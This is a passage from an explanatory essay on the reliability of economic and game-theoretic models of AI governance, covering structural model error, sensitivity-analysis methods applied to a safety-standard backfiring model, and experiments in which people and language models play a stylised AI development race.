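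*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) replied that the mathematics does not support so strong a conclusion. A system is structurally unstable if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains at least one model that behaves in a qualitatively different way. We can't infer from this how many nearby models do so, or how large their errors are. By this standard the solar system is unstable, yet astronomers predict it very well. The usual definition also doesn't apply to the fish model, because it requires each state to have only one possible previous state, and densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

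They also object to calling the two fish laws close just because their predictions are similar for the first week. An analyst can add any bounded function to a model and keep the change as small as desired by multiplying the function by a small enough number. Some of the resulting models will soon diverge from the original and others will follow it indefinitely, so we can learn little about typical errors from one carefully chosen example.

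Nabergall and colleagues accept that a model's structure sometimes matters most. For example, a week or more before Hurricane Sandy, European forecasters correctly predicted that it would hit New York, while an American model showed it heading out to sea. They conclude that researchers have to examine each kind of model separately. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, had already defended climate science against the argument, and Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that the criticisms fail. Frigg and Smith limit their claim to models whose dynamics are structurally unstable, so someone still has to find out which models those are.

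We can try this on the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It assumes that a winner with safety level $s$ avoids disaster with probability $s$, a straight line that nobody has tested. Suppose the probability is $s^k$ instead. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, they choose

$$s = \frac{k\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams and $\mu = e = 1$, the original model ($k = 1$) gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Setting $k$ to 1.1 changes the assumed probability by at most 0.035, and the chance of disaster falls only to 48 percent. The error doesn't build up because the teams choose once, whereas the fish model repeatedly feeds its output back in.

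With $k = 2$, which means that the last steps of safety work do the most good, both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. An analyst who knew the number of teams, their enmity and the range of capability exactly could therefore be wrong by 50 percentage points. Varying the parameters reveals neither large errors in the form of the equations nor the small errors that ruined the casino. The large errors are probably the greater danger for most of the AI models in this literature, because these models solve for an equilibrium instead of simulating a long chain of events.

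### Implicit models and invalid arguments

Defenders of modelling reply that people who reject explicit models still use implicit ones. A legislator who says a weak safety standard is better than nothing assumes that no firm will do less because another firm has to do more. Writing down the firms' profits makes the assumption visible. Pindyck partly accepts this reply. He objects to hiding expert opinion in a complicated model, but recommends putting it into a simple one.

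A model can also show that an argument is invalid without predicting anything, because one coherent counterexample is enough. The argument that a minimum standard can't reduce safety works for a single firm, but the backfiring model is a counterexample with two firms, whether or not real safety costs are squared.

The supporter of the standard can repair the argument by adding a premise, for example that deployers cannot replace the developer's safety work. The model has then shown that the original argument was incomplete and that the supporter must defend the added premise. The model is a much weaker objection if the supporter claimed only that weak standards usually do no harm, because answering that claim requires evidence about how often the conditions for backfiring occur.

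Pindyck uses economic theory in much the same way against the "Limits to Growth" models of the 1970s, which predicted that the world would run short of oil, metals and other resources and that economies would contract. He objects that a resource's price rises as it becomes scarce, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. He adds that most resource prices fell over the following forty years, but the gap in the argument was clear without that evidence.

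He also praises the early climate models for helping economists understand how emissions, temperature and output are related. He objects to using such models to make forecasts or choose an optimal policy, so his criticism mostly doesn't apply to a qualitative result such as the possibility of backfiring. Frigg and colleagues also say that a model can aid understanding while being unsuitable for quantitative prediction, but they think structural error may threaten long-term qualitative predictions too. Their caution seems right for qualitative rankings of policies, since the two versions of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's testing model recommended different instruments.

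### Does Pindyck's alternative escape his criticism?

Pindyck regards cutting emissions as insurance against a catastrophe and doesn't conclude that governments should wait. He proposes a simpler way to decide how much to spend. Experts would agree on a few catastrophic outcomes, plausible probabilities for them, and the cut in emissions needed to prevent them. Dividing the present value of avoiding the catastrophes by the total cut gives a rough social cost of carbon. He compares this to Cold War assessments of nuclear war, which were made without reliable data or models but still helped people judge the benefits of arms control.

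In Pindyck's illustration, output fifty years from now has a 20 percent chance of being 10 percent lower, a 10 percent chance of being 30 percent lower and a 5 percent chance of being 50 percent lower. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of output. Discounted to the present, that loss is worth 4.6 percent of that year's output at a rate of 1 percent, but 0.7 percent at a rate of 5 percent. Choosing a discount rate is as much a problem as before, and he suggests trying several. His objection to arbitrary distributions also applies to these probabilities.

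His method does make the guesses easier to see. A critic can dispute the 5 percent directly, without first working out what a damage function implies. He expects experts to agree more easily on a few catastrophic outcomes than on the details of a large model. That seems optimistic for AI, where published estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ greatly.

The alternative has a more serious gap when it is used to choose among AI rules. Everyone in Pindyck's debate agrees that lower emissions mean less warming, so experts only have to estimate how large a cut is needed. A safety standard for deployers, however, could increase or reduce safety, depending on how developers respond. Experts could tell a government how much it should be willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe, but they would need an explicit or implicit model of that response to judge whether a particular rule would help.

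### What climate economists did next

Climate economists mostly kept their models and extended them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes newer models that include tipping points, which are irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, that occur at random and become more likely as the planet warms. Including five tipping points that affect each other raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. This partly answers Pindyck's complaint that the models left out catastrophes, but it also means modellers have more hazard rates and damages to choose. That increase is almost as large as the gap between Nordhaus and Stern.

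The extended models have also produced some qualitative insights, including one that an economist could have missed without a model. The social cost of carbon drops as soon as a tipping event occurs, because there is no longer any point in paying to prevent it, but it can jump instead if that event makes others more likely.

Some of the inputs have improved. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that climate sensitivity was most likely between 2.5 and 4 degrees, with a best estimate of 3. Researchers compared the climate part of Nordhaus's 2016 model with much more detailed climate models and found that its parameters were badly set. The 2023 version uses a different climate module. AI modellers have no detailed, tested simulation to check their equations against. Experts still disagree on the discount rate, and a survey of them found a median of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

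Testing more scenarios has not removed structural error either. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that their energy model compares the lifetime costs of power plants instead of the profits investors expect. Risk-averse investors would probably find renewables less attractive than the model assumes, whatever the values of its other inputs.

### Useful and ornamental models

Pindyck notes that an economist's choice of discount rate nearly settles the social cost of carbon, whichever model they use. A model used this way adds little, because its conclusion is little more than one of its inputs in another form. The backfiring result, by contrast, follows from two firms each pursuing profit, but it isn't written into either firm's profit function, and most people would not have guessed it.

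A useful model should also help us work out what to look for in the world. If the model predicted that a deployer-only rule would backfire, but developers kept up their safety work after it was introduced, that would count against the model. When the conclusion is an optimal number, it is harder to know what that number corresponds to in the world. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when they use our best estimates of real quantities than when they use "optimal" ones from imperfect simulations. A regulator could reasonably adopt the testing model's idea of a limited trial before release, but base the number of users on experience with similar products.

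One paper can contain both kinds of result. Gan's finding that the contest for the prize accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the two thresholds adds little, because the assumed racing speed largely determines that figure. The paper's argument that the White House Accord leaves laboratories with the same reason to hurry is more useful, because a critic can challenge it by showing how the audits would make speed less profitable.

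## How widely the parameters must be varied

Modellers often respond to doubts about their parameter values by reporting that the result held when they varied them. This is good evidence only if the test gave the result a real chance of failing. The most common test changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their usual values. It can miss a failure even in a model with two parameters.

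*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) separates two tasks that modellers often confuse. An uncertainty analysis measures how much a model's output varies when its inputs do, while a sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that variation. A modeller with a qualitative conclusion needs both, because readers will want to know whether the conclusion ever fails and, if so, what makes it fail.

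### A failure that single changes miss

A legislator might ask whether a deployer-only standard at 70 percent of the unregulated safety level could backfire. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, it backfires whenever the lower edge of the backfiring band is below 70 percent. We again vary the developer's revenue share $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 and the cost ratio $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 2. The baseline is $\delta = 0.35$ and $\kappa = 1$, the midpoints of these ranges when $\kappa$ is measured on a logarithmic scale.

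| Change from the baseline | $\delta$ | $\kappa$ | Lower edge, relative to unregulated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 1 | 82.5% |
| Highest revenue share | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| Lowest cost ratio | 0.35 | 0.5 | 74% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |

When the analyst varies one parameter at a time, the edge never drops below about 74 percent, so the analyst would report that the standard is harmless throughout both ranges. When both parameters change together, the edge drops to 67 percent and the standard makes the product 30 percent less safe.

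Made separately, the two changes lower the edge by 7.5 and 8.4 percentage points. Subtracting both from the baseline gives 66.6 percent, which is almost exactly the result of making both changes together. The analyst therefore had enough information to find the failure, but checked the conclusion after each change instead of adding the effects. The same mistake is possible in a linear model, where effects always add. Saltelli and colleagues accept single changes as adequate for linear models. They are adequate for measuring each parameter's influence, but a modeller who wants to know whether a conclusion still holds must combine the effects.

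The effects of varying each parameter separately can't simply be added up when parameters interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes an example from climate economics. In one set of simulations, long-run uncertainty about economic growth and the risk of a climate tipping point each raised the social cost of carbon, but including both raised it no further than including just one. Adding their separate effects would therefore have overestimated the cost.

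The result also depends on the baseline. If the analyst in the table had started from a revenue share of 0.45 instead of 0.35, lowering $\kappa$ alone to 0.5 would have brought the edge down to 69 percent and revealed the problem. Two careful analysts using the same model, ranges and method could therefore disagree about whether the standard is safe if they started from different baselines.

### The empty corners

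Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a geometric argument against single changes in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Rescale every parameter so that its range has length 1 and the baseline is in the middle. With two parameters, the possible combinations fill a square, with three a cube, and with more a higher-dimensional cube. Changing one parameter moves the model at most half a unit from the centre, so all the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With $k$ parameters, the ball fills this share of the cube:

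$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79 percent with two parameters and 52 percent with three, but only about 0.25 percent with ten. Even this is generous, because the tested points lie on a cross inside the ball and leave the rest of it empty.

In the backfiring example, the 70 percent standard backfires only for combinations outside the circle, near the corner where $\delta$ is high and $\kappa$ is low. The corners of a cube also get further from its centre as parameters are added. With ten parameters, a corner is more than three times as far from the centre as any point reached by changing a single parameter.

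The argument is about how much of the space a test leaves unexplored, not how likely the conclusion is to fail there. If every value in both ranges is equally likely, the 70 percent standard backfires in only about 1.3 percent of combinations. A defender of the single-change test could add that the corner may be impossible in practice, perhaps because no developer with such cheap safety work ever receives half the revenue. That defence is reasonable if the modeller has evidence for it, but a test that never reaches the corner can't provide that evidence.

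Varying everything at random doesn't fully solve the problem either. With 100 random combinations, the analyst in this example would have a 28 percent chance of finding no failure. If a conclusion about a model with ten parameters fails only when all ten are in the worse half of their ranges, the failures occupy 1/1,024 of the space. A thousand random runs would miss them all more than a third of the time. In general, if none of $n$ random runs fails, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that the share of the sampled space that fails is below about $3/n$, but those rare failures might still be the ones that matter.

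If a modeller can prove which way each parameter moves the result, they need to test only the least favourable combination of extreme values, which can take far fewer runs than sampling. Here the band's edge moves in only one direction as each parameter rises, so a single run at the highest $\delta$ and the lowest $\kappa$ would have answered the legislator's question. Without such a proof, the modeller should search deliberately for failures as well as sampling at random.

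### Screening many parameters

The statistician Max Morris proposed a way to find out which parameters matter in a large model with relatively few runs. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes each parameter in turn by a fixed step, and records how much the output changes. The analyst repeats this from perhaps ten or twenty other starting points, then calculates two numbers for each parameter. The average change, ignoring its sign, measures how influential the parameter is. The spread of the changes measures how much that influence depends on the starting point.

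Raising $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the edge by 16.7 percentage points when $\kappa$ is 0.5, but by only 11.1 when $\kappa$ is 2. The average of the two effects is 13.9, and the difference between them shows that the effect of $\delta$ depends on $\kappa$. In a full Morris analysis, a large spread could also mean that the edge doesn't change linearly with $\delta$, and the analyst can't tell from the average and spread which explanation is right.

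Each run still changes only one parameter from the previous run, but Saltelli and colleagues classify the method as global because it repeats these changes in many parts of the parameter space. It needs a range and a step size for each parameter but not a full probability distribution. It is best for deciding which parameters to leave out of an analysis that takes more computation.

### Sobol indices

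Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2017), in *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm to compute the total sensitivity index?*, set out the two most widely used. For an output $Y$ and a parameter $X_j$, they are

$$S_j = \frac{V\big(E(Y\mid X_j)\big)}{V(Y)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{E\big(V(Y\mid X_{\sim j})\big)}{V(Y)}.$$

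Here $E$ is an average, $V$ is a variance and $X_{\sim j}$ means all the parameters except $X_j$. The first-order index $S_j$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of $X_j$. The total index $T_j$ is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned the true values of all the other parameters. The difference $T_j - S_j$ is the share due to interactions between $X_j$ and the other parameters, and it is zero if there are none.

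We can calculate both by hand if each parameter in the backfiring model takes only its two extreme values and all four combinations are equally likely.

| $\delta$ | $\kappa$ | Lower edge | Does a 70% standard backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 83.3% | No (0) |
| 0.2 | 2 | 94.4% | No (0) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.7% | Yes (1) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 83.3% | No (0) |

The four values of the edge have a variance of 98.4 squared percentage points. The average edge is 88.9 percent when $\delta$ is 0.2 and 75 percent when it is 0.5, and the variance of these two averages is 48.2. The first-order index of $\delta$ is therefore 48.2/98.4, or 0.49. The variance between the two values of $\delta$ is 69.4 when $\kappa$ is 0.5 and 30.9 when $\kappa$ is 2. These average 50.2, so the total index of $\delta$ is 50.2/98.4, or 0.51. By symmetry, $\kappa$ has the same indices, and interaction accounts for only 2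 percent of the variance.

The legislator's question has a yes-or-no answer, which we can code as 1 or 0. The last column then has a variance of 0.1875. Its average is 0 when $\delta$ is 0.2 and 0.5 when $\delta$ is 0.5. These two averages have a variance of 0.0625, so the first-order index is one third. The total index is two thirds, so interaction now accounts for a third of the variance, although the model and the parameter values are the same.

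The contrast is greater if every value in both ranges is equally likely. Interaction between the parameters then accounts for about 1 percent of the variance of the edge but about 79 percent of the variance of the answer. A smooth, nearly additive model can therefore produce a qualitative conclusion that depends mainly on a combination of parameters. Qualitative claims about thresholds need a finer test than quantitative claims do.

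### What the indices require

For larger models, the analyst estimates the indices from random samples. To get the total index of a parameter, the analyst runs the model at $N$ random points, then runs it again at the same points with fresh random values for that parameter alone. Half the average squared difference between the paired outputs estimates the numerator of $T_j$. Doing this for all $k$ parameters takes $N(k+1)$ runs, so ten parameters and 1,000 points require 11,000 runs. Most of the AI models discussed so far solve quickly enough for this to be easy. First-order indices can require fewer runs, because the analyst can plot the output against each parameter, fit a smooth curve and calculate how much the curve varies.

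A bigger obstacle is that Sobol indices require a probability distribution for every parameter. The usual way of dividing up the variance also assumes that the parameters are independent. Suppose better records narrowed the two extreme values of $\kappa$ in the example to 0.8 and 1.25. The first-order index of $\delta$ would rise from 0.49 to 0.91, even though nothing about revenue sharing had changed. An index measures the modeller's uncertainty about a parameter as well as the parameter's role in the model. A regulator who rejects Bayesian priors for lack of evidence has the same reason to be wary of Sobol indices.

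### Sorting the runs

Monte Carlo filtering suits qualitative claims better because it starts from the claim. The analyst draws many combinations of parameters, runs the model on each, and sorts the runs by whether the conclusion holds. The analyst then compares the values of each parameter in the two groups. If they look alike, the parameter has no visible effect by itself. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, calls this use of a model "factor mapping" because the analyst traces an outcome back to the inputs that produce it.

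A deployer-only standard at 80 percent of the unregulated level backfires in 24 percent of parameter combinations when every value in the two ranges is equally likely. Filtering gives the following comparison.

| Condition | Share of runs that backfire | Share of other runs |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ below 1 | 78% | 19% |
| $\delta$ above 0.4 | 68% | 22% |

Both parameters matter. Analysts often compare parameters using the Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups in the share of runs below any given value. It is 61 percentage points for the cost ratio $\kappa$ and 48 for $\delta$, so $\kappa$ separates the groups somewhat better.

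Filtering requires parameter ranges, a rule for drawing values from them and an exact statement of what would count as failure. Writing that statement helps a modeller make a vague claim precise. The percentages still depend on the sampling rule, as they do in every method based on counting runs. If a conclusion failed only when two parameters were both high or both low, each parameter on its own might look the same in the runs where the conclusion held and the runs where it failed. The analyst should therefore also plot pairs of parameters or use scenario discovery to look for combinations. Filtering also needs enough failures to compare, and 1,000 random runs would produce only about 13 under the 70 percent standard.

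The costs of the methods differ greatly in a model with ten parameters:

| Method | What the modeller must supply | Typical number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes | Baseline and ranges | 21 |
| Morris screening, 20 starting points | Ranges and step sizes | 220 |
| Total Sobol indices, 1,000 points | A distribution for each parameter | 11,000 |
| Monte Carlo filtering | A sampling rule and a definition of failure | 1,000 or more |

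### What modellers usually do

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed how scientists analyse their models. They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields. After removing duplicates and 44 papers without a suitable analysis, they had 280. They classified 41 percent of these papers as using global sensitivity analysis and 34 percent as changing one input at a time. In the other 25 percent, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Only about 7 percent of the papers used a clearly linear model.

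The share of papers that fail to explore the possible inputs properly depends on how one treats the unclear cases. The review's abstract puts it at 42 percent, while its conclusion gives a range from just over 20 percent to 65 percent. The low figure assumes that every model of unclear form was linear. An earlier article, UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), reported Saltelli's figure of 96 percent. That figure probably came from an automated text search, which the 2019 review says is likely to miss simple but sound analyses. The safest conclusion is that at least a fifth of even the most cited papers used an inadequate method, and quite possibly many more did. In economics and finance, the field closest to most AI governance models, eight of the 18 papers changed one input at a time and five used a global method, but that is a small sample.

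Saltelli and colleagues suggest some understandable reasons why modellers vary one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, because any change in the output must be due to that input. Varying all the inputs together is also more likely to crash the model, although such crashes can help modellers find programming errors. A less innocent reason is that a full analysis may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results, which tempts modellers to narrow the input ranges until the output looks respectable. Saltelli and colleagues add that regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to deter regulation, while regulators tend to understate it. An AI company that wanted to discredit a safety standard would therefore have a motive to insist on very wide ranges, so wide ranges need as much justification as narrow ones.

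The version of the backfiring model with performance has nine parameters: the revenue share, two revenue rates, and three cost parameters for each of the two firms. The grid of 49,686 games varied only the revenue share, so it is closer to a single-change test than its size suggests.

### Fewer parameters by rescaling

Before running any test, a modeller can often reduce the number of parameters by changing the units. The one-attribute backfiring model has four: revenue $r$, the cost parameters $c_0$ and $c_1$, and the revenue share $\delta$. Measure safety in units of $r/c_1$, so that $s_0 = (r/c_1)z_0$ and $s_1 = (r/c_1)z_1$. The two firms' profits become

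$$\frac{r^2}{c_1}\left[\delta z_1 - \kappa z_0^2\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{r^2}{c_1}\left[(1-\delta)z_1 - (z_1-z_0)^2\right].$$

Multiplying all of a firm's profits by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so the factor $r^2/c_1$ has no effect on behaviour, and only $\delta$ and $\kappa$ are left. This is why the backfiring band doesn't depend on revenue when we express it as a fraction of the unregulated level. Doubling $r$ doubles the unregulated level and both ends of the band, so the fractions stay the same.

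Rescaling shrinks a grid with ten values for each parameter from 10,000 runs to 100. In the version of the model that includes performance, choosing separate units for performance, safety and money reduces the nine parameters to six.

The same trick explains a result in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, their safety depends on the range of capability $\mu$, the enmity $e$ and the number of teams $n$ only through the ratio $\mu/(en)$, so an analyst can vary one number instead of three. If $\mu$ is between 1 and 2, $e$ between 0.5 and 1, and $n$ between two and five, the ratio ranges from 0.2 to 2. As it rises across that range, the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to zero.

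Revenue cancels only from claims about fractions of the unregulated level, and only because of the model's form. If the deployer paid a fixed cost $F$ to serve the market, the rescaled game would contain the extra term $Fc_1/r^2$, and these claims would depend on revenue too.

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, provide another example, a model of companies whose employees use personal AI accounts at work. They assume that a company can enforce only a quarter of a safety framework's normal protections on such accounts. The unenforceable part is the gap, and it shrinks as the company adopts more of seven types of technical control:

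$$\text{gap} = \text{initial gap} \times (1 - 0.9c),$$

where $c$ is the share of controls in use. The assumed quarter affects the initial gap but cancels from the proportional reduction, which is 90 percent when all seven controls are in use. Bello and Hastings use fixed values throughout and claim only to show the direction of the effect. Varying the quarter would add nothing to that claim, since any positive number in place of 0.9 makes the gap shrink. But this is because the formula already assumes that controls work. A result can survive every possible variation simply because the modeller put it in at the start.

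### What to report

Saltelli and colleagues recommend building an analysis around a specific question and being frank about where the uncertainty in the inputs came from. A modeller who claims that a result holds when the parameters are varied should therefore give each parameter's range and the reason for it, describe how the values were drawn and whether they varied together, and state how often the conclusion failed and at which parameter values. The modeller should also list everything that stayed fixed, because sampling cannot test an assumption that is the same in every run.

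The analysis of the 70 percent standard varied the revenue share from 0.2 to 0.5 and the cost ratio $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 2. Both ranges were illustrative and not based on market data. With values spread evenly and independently, the standard backfired in 1.3 percent of combinations, or 4.2 percent when the values were spread evenly over $1/\kappa$ instead of $\kappa$. All the failures had a revenue share above 0.43 and a cost ratio below 0.67, and safety fell by 30 percent in each. The analysis assumed squared costs, a single deployer, a revenue split that did not respond to the law, and a deployer that could replace any safety work the developer left out.

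## Whether experiments can supply the missing numbers

To vary a parameter, a modeller needs a range for it, and the ranges for how firms and states behave have mostly come from convention. In some AI governance models, players always choose the option with the highest payoff, while in others they copy players who got higher payoffs. Researchers can test these assumptions without access to an AI company by giving people or language models the payoffs from a governance model and recording what they choose. They can also use those choices to estimate behavioural parameters, which describe how strongly players respond to payoffs. They can't estimate the payoffs, because they set those themselves. For example, if they tell participants that the maximum risk is 60 percent, they can't use the participants' choices to estimate the risk at a real laboratory.

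### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main regressions included 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more within the round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds.

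The player with more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Winners and tied players, but not losers, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Someone who moved Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 percent maximum faced a 40 percent risk.

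Two players who always move Safe each expect 59 units. Two who always move Unsafe each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. A pair therefore has far more to gain from restraint in the high-risk groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected people to move Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players moved Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 10 percentage points in either direction.

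The 10 percent group was added after the first results had differed from the model's predictions. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the others in a direct comparison. But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, and the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that the level of risk affected behaviour.

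### What the players seemed to respond to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices. They call what they found exploratory because they chose these analyses after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and a search through many patterns will turn up some by chance.

The strongest pattern was an apparent response to the rival. After playing Safe, a player had about 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more often than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent response may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

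*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides weaker evidence on race position than its title implies. After a round in which both players moved Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of an Unsafe move. This result was barely significant, and not significant in a regression that left out the player's first move. If the player had just moved Unsafe, each extra step of lead was instead associated with higher odds, by an estimated 20 percent or so. Players also get ahead by moving Unsafe, so a lead partly reflects their earlier habits.

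Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A group racing alone against a deadline would have provided a comparison.

### Selection strength and mutation

Evolutionary models, such as the imitation game of Han, Pereira and colleagues, describe a population in which successful strategies spread. A player using strategy B meets one using strategy A, compares their payoffs $f_B$ and $f_A$, and switches to A with probability

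$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_A-f_B)}}.$$

The selection strength $\beta$ determines how much payoffs affect whether players switch strategies. If it is zero, players switch half the time regardless of payoffs. The mutation rate $\mu$ is the chance that a player ignores payoffs and tries a strategy at random.

Fernández Domingos and Han applied such a model to their race with four strategies. A player could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the opponent's last one. Their reference setting had a selection strength of 2 and a mutation rate of 0.02, which they describe as a standard choice. At that selection strength, a player who meets someone earning 10 units more is almost certain to switch to that person's strategy. The best fit to the participants had a selection strength of 0.01, which lowers the chance of switching to 52.5 percent. The researchers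 fitted only the selection strength, after fixing the mutation rate at 0.05.

The difference has a large effect on predictions. Suppose a large population has two strategies, one of which always earns 10 units more, and a mutating player picks either with equal probability. The better strategy settles at about 99 percent of the population under the customary values, but at about 70 percent under the fitted values.

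Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the four-strategy model in *Humans Are More Diverse*. At the customary parameter values, it predicts Unsafe play of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent when the maximum risk is 10, 60 and 90 percent respectively. The model thus predicts a near-total switch to Safe play between 60 and 90 percent, but the participants' behaviour did not change between those levels. Varying the selection strength within the usual range would not have revealed this mismatch. Fernández Domingos and Han report that the model's results are stable for values above 1, but the value that fitted people was a hundred times lower.

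Some predictions don't depend on these two parameters. For example, the 78 percent risk threshold at which safety starts to spread in the imitation game depends only on the payoffs. The prediction that almost every team becomes safe above some threshold also requires strong selection and little mutation, so a regulator should be prepared for a much more gradual change.

Other modellers cannot reuse the fitted selection strength, because its value depends on the units of the payoffs. A value of 0.01 per experimental unit is the same as 0.5 per pound, and we cannot work out from either figure what value to use for a prize of billions of dollars. The participants also could not imitate successful players, because each ran one race and never saw how other pairs had done. The fitted value therefore mainly describes how noisy their choices were. If all four strategies were equally common, exactly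 half of all moves would be Unsafe at every level of risk. The participants' actual share of Unsafe moves was not far from half, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the model has the right strategies.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had the race played by language models, which are much cheaper to test than people. Each model received the rules and the current state of the race in a text prompt and replied with a move. Two copies of the same model played against each other.

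The table compares average rates of Unsafe play. The figures for people leave out the first round. Qwen2.5-7B is a small open model, tested here with a story about technology companies.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary model, customary values | People | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% | 0% | 57.7% | 100% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% | 0% | 49.6% | 72.3% |
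| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% | 0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |

Pham and colleagues had Qwen play a game framed by eight different stories, with identical rules and payoffs. Qwen never chose Unsafe in the technology story, but in some of the others it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time. Its behaviour also depended on which letter stood for Safe. With P, six of the stories produced different behaviour from an abstract version of the game, while none did with Q.

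Qwen's zeros are not good evidence of caution. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but in a test accompanying the stories it updated the state of the race correctly in only 12.5 percent of cases. Pham and colleagues conclude that its moves show how it responds to prompts and do not show that it understood the race.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human averages, but it seems to have reached them in a different way. When Pham and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each group's next move, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A modeller who used GPT-5.4-nano to predict what happens when a rival slows down could therefore be badly wrong, even though its average rate of Unsafe play is similar to people's.

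The models also differed widely, with Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranging from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played.

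### Language models as regulators

An earlier study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), tested whether language models could stand in for a whole regulatory system. It assigned three copies of a model the roles of user, developer and regulator. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. Enforcing the rules lowers the regulator's payoff, but the regulator receives a reward for catching a developer that breaks them.

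In some games, users could see the regulator's reputation and make their trust conditional on it. In one-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects in the two models tested. With GPT-4o, users trusted more, developers complied more and regulators enforced more. With Mistral Large, users withheld their trust, developers broke the rules and regulators did not enforce them.

Game theory predicts cooperation when the cost of enforcement is low and a breakdown of cooperation when it is high. GPT-4o matched the prediction only when the cost was low, and Mistral only when it was high. A researcher who tested one model at one cost could have reported that language models confirm the theory or that they contradict it, depending on which model and cost they chose.

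Buscemi and colleagues suggest that language-model agents may add realism, because their training data include how people talk about regulators and AI companies. They also warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results, much as the choice of participants does in a human experiment. But a researcher can at least describe the population from which human participants were drawn, and it is much less clear what population GPT-4o represents.

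### Do the results transfer?

The best case for experiments is that they can test whether people behave as a model predicts when they face exactly its payoffs. If people don't, the model's supporters have to explain why an AI laboratory would. The experiment with volunteers tested the predicted switch to Safe play between 60 and 90 percent risk in this way. Its exploratory findings also agree with a large literature on repeated games, in which players often copy each other's last move. Pham and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models reproduced the qualitative results of three out of four human experiments.

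Defenders of the evolutionary model can reasonably reply that it describes where a population ends up after many rounds of imitation, while the volunteers played for about nine rounds with £2 at stake. A laboratory with billions at stake would hire people to calculate the payoffs, so its behaviour might be closer to strong selection than the volunteers' was. But a laboratory also has internal politics, public commitments and a founder with strong opinions. We don't know whether these affect its decisions more than the calculated payoffs do, so a modeller should test a prediction under both weak and strong selection.

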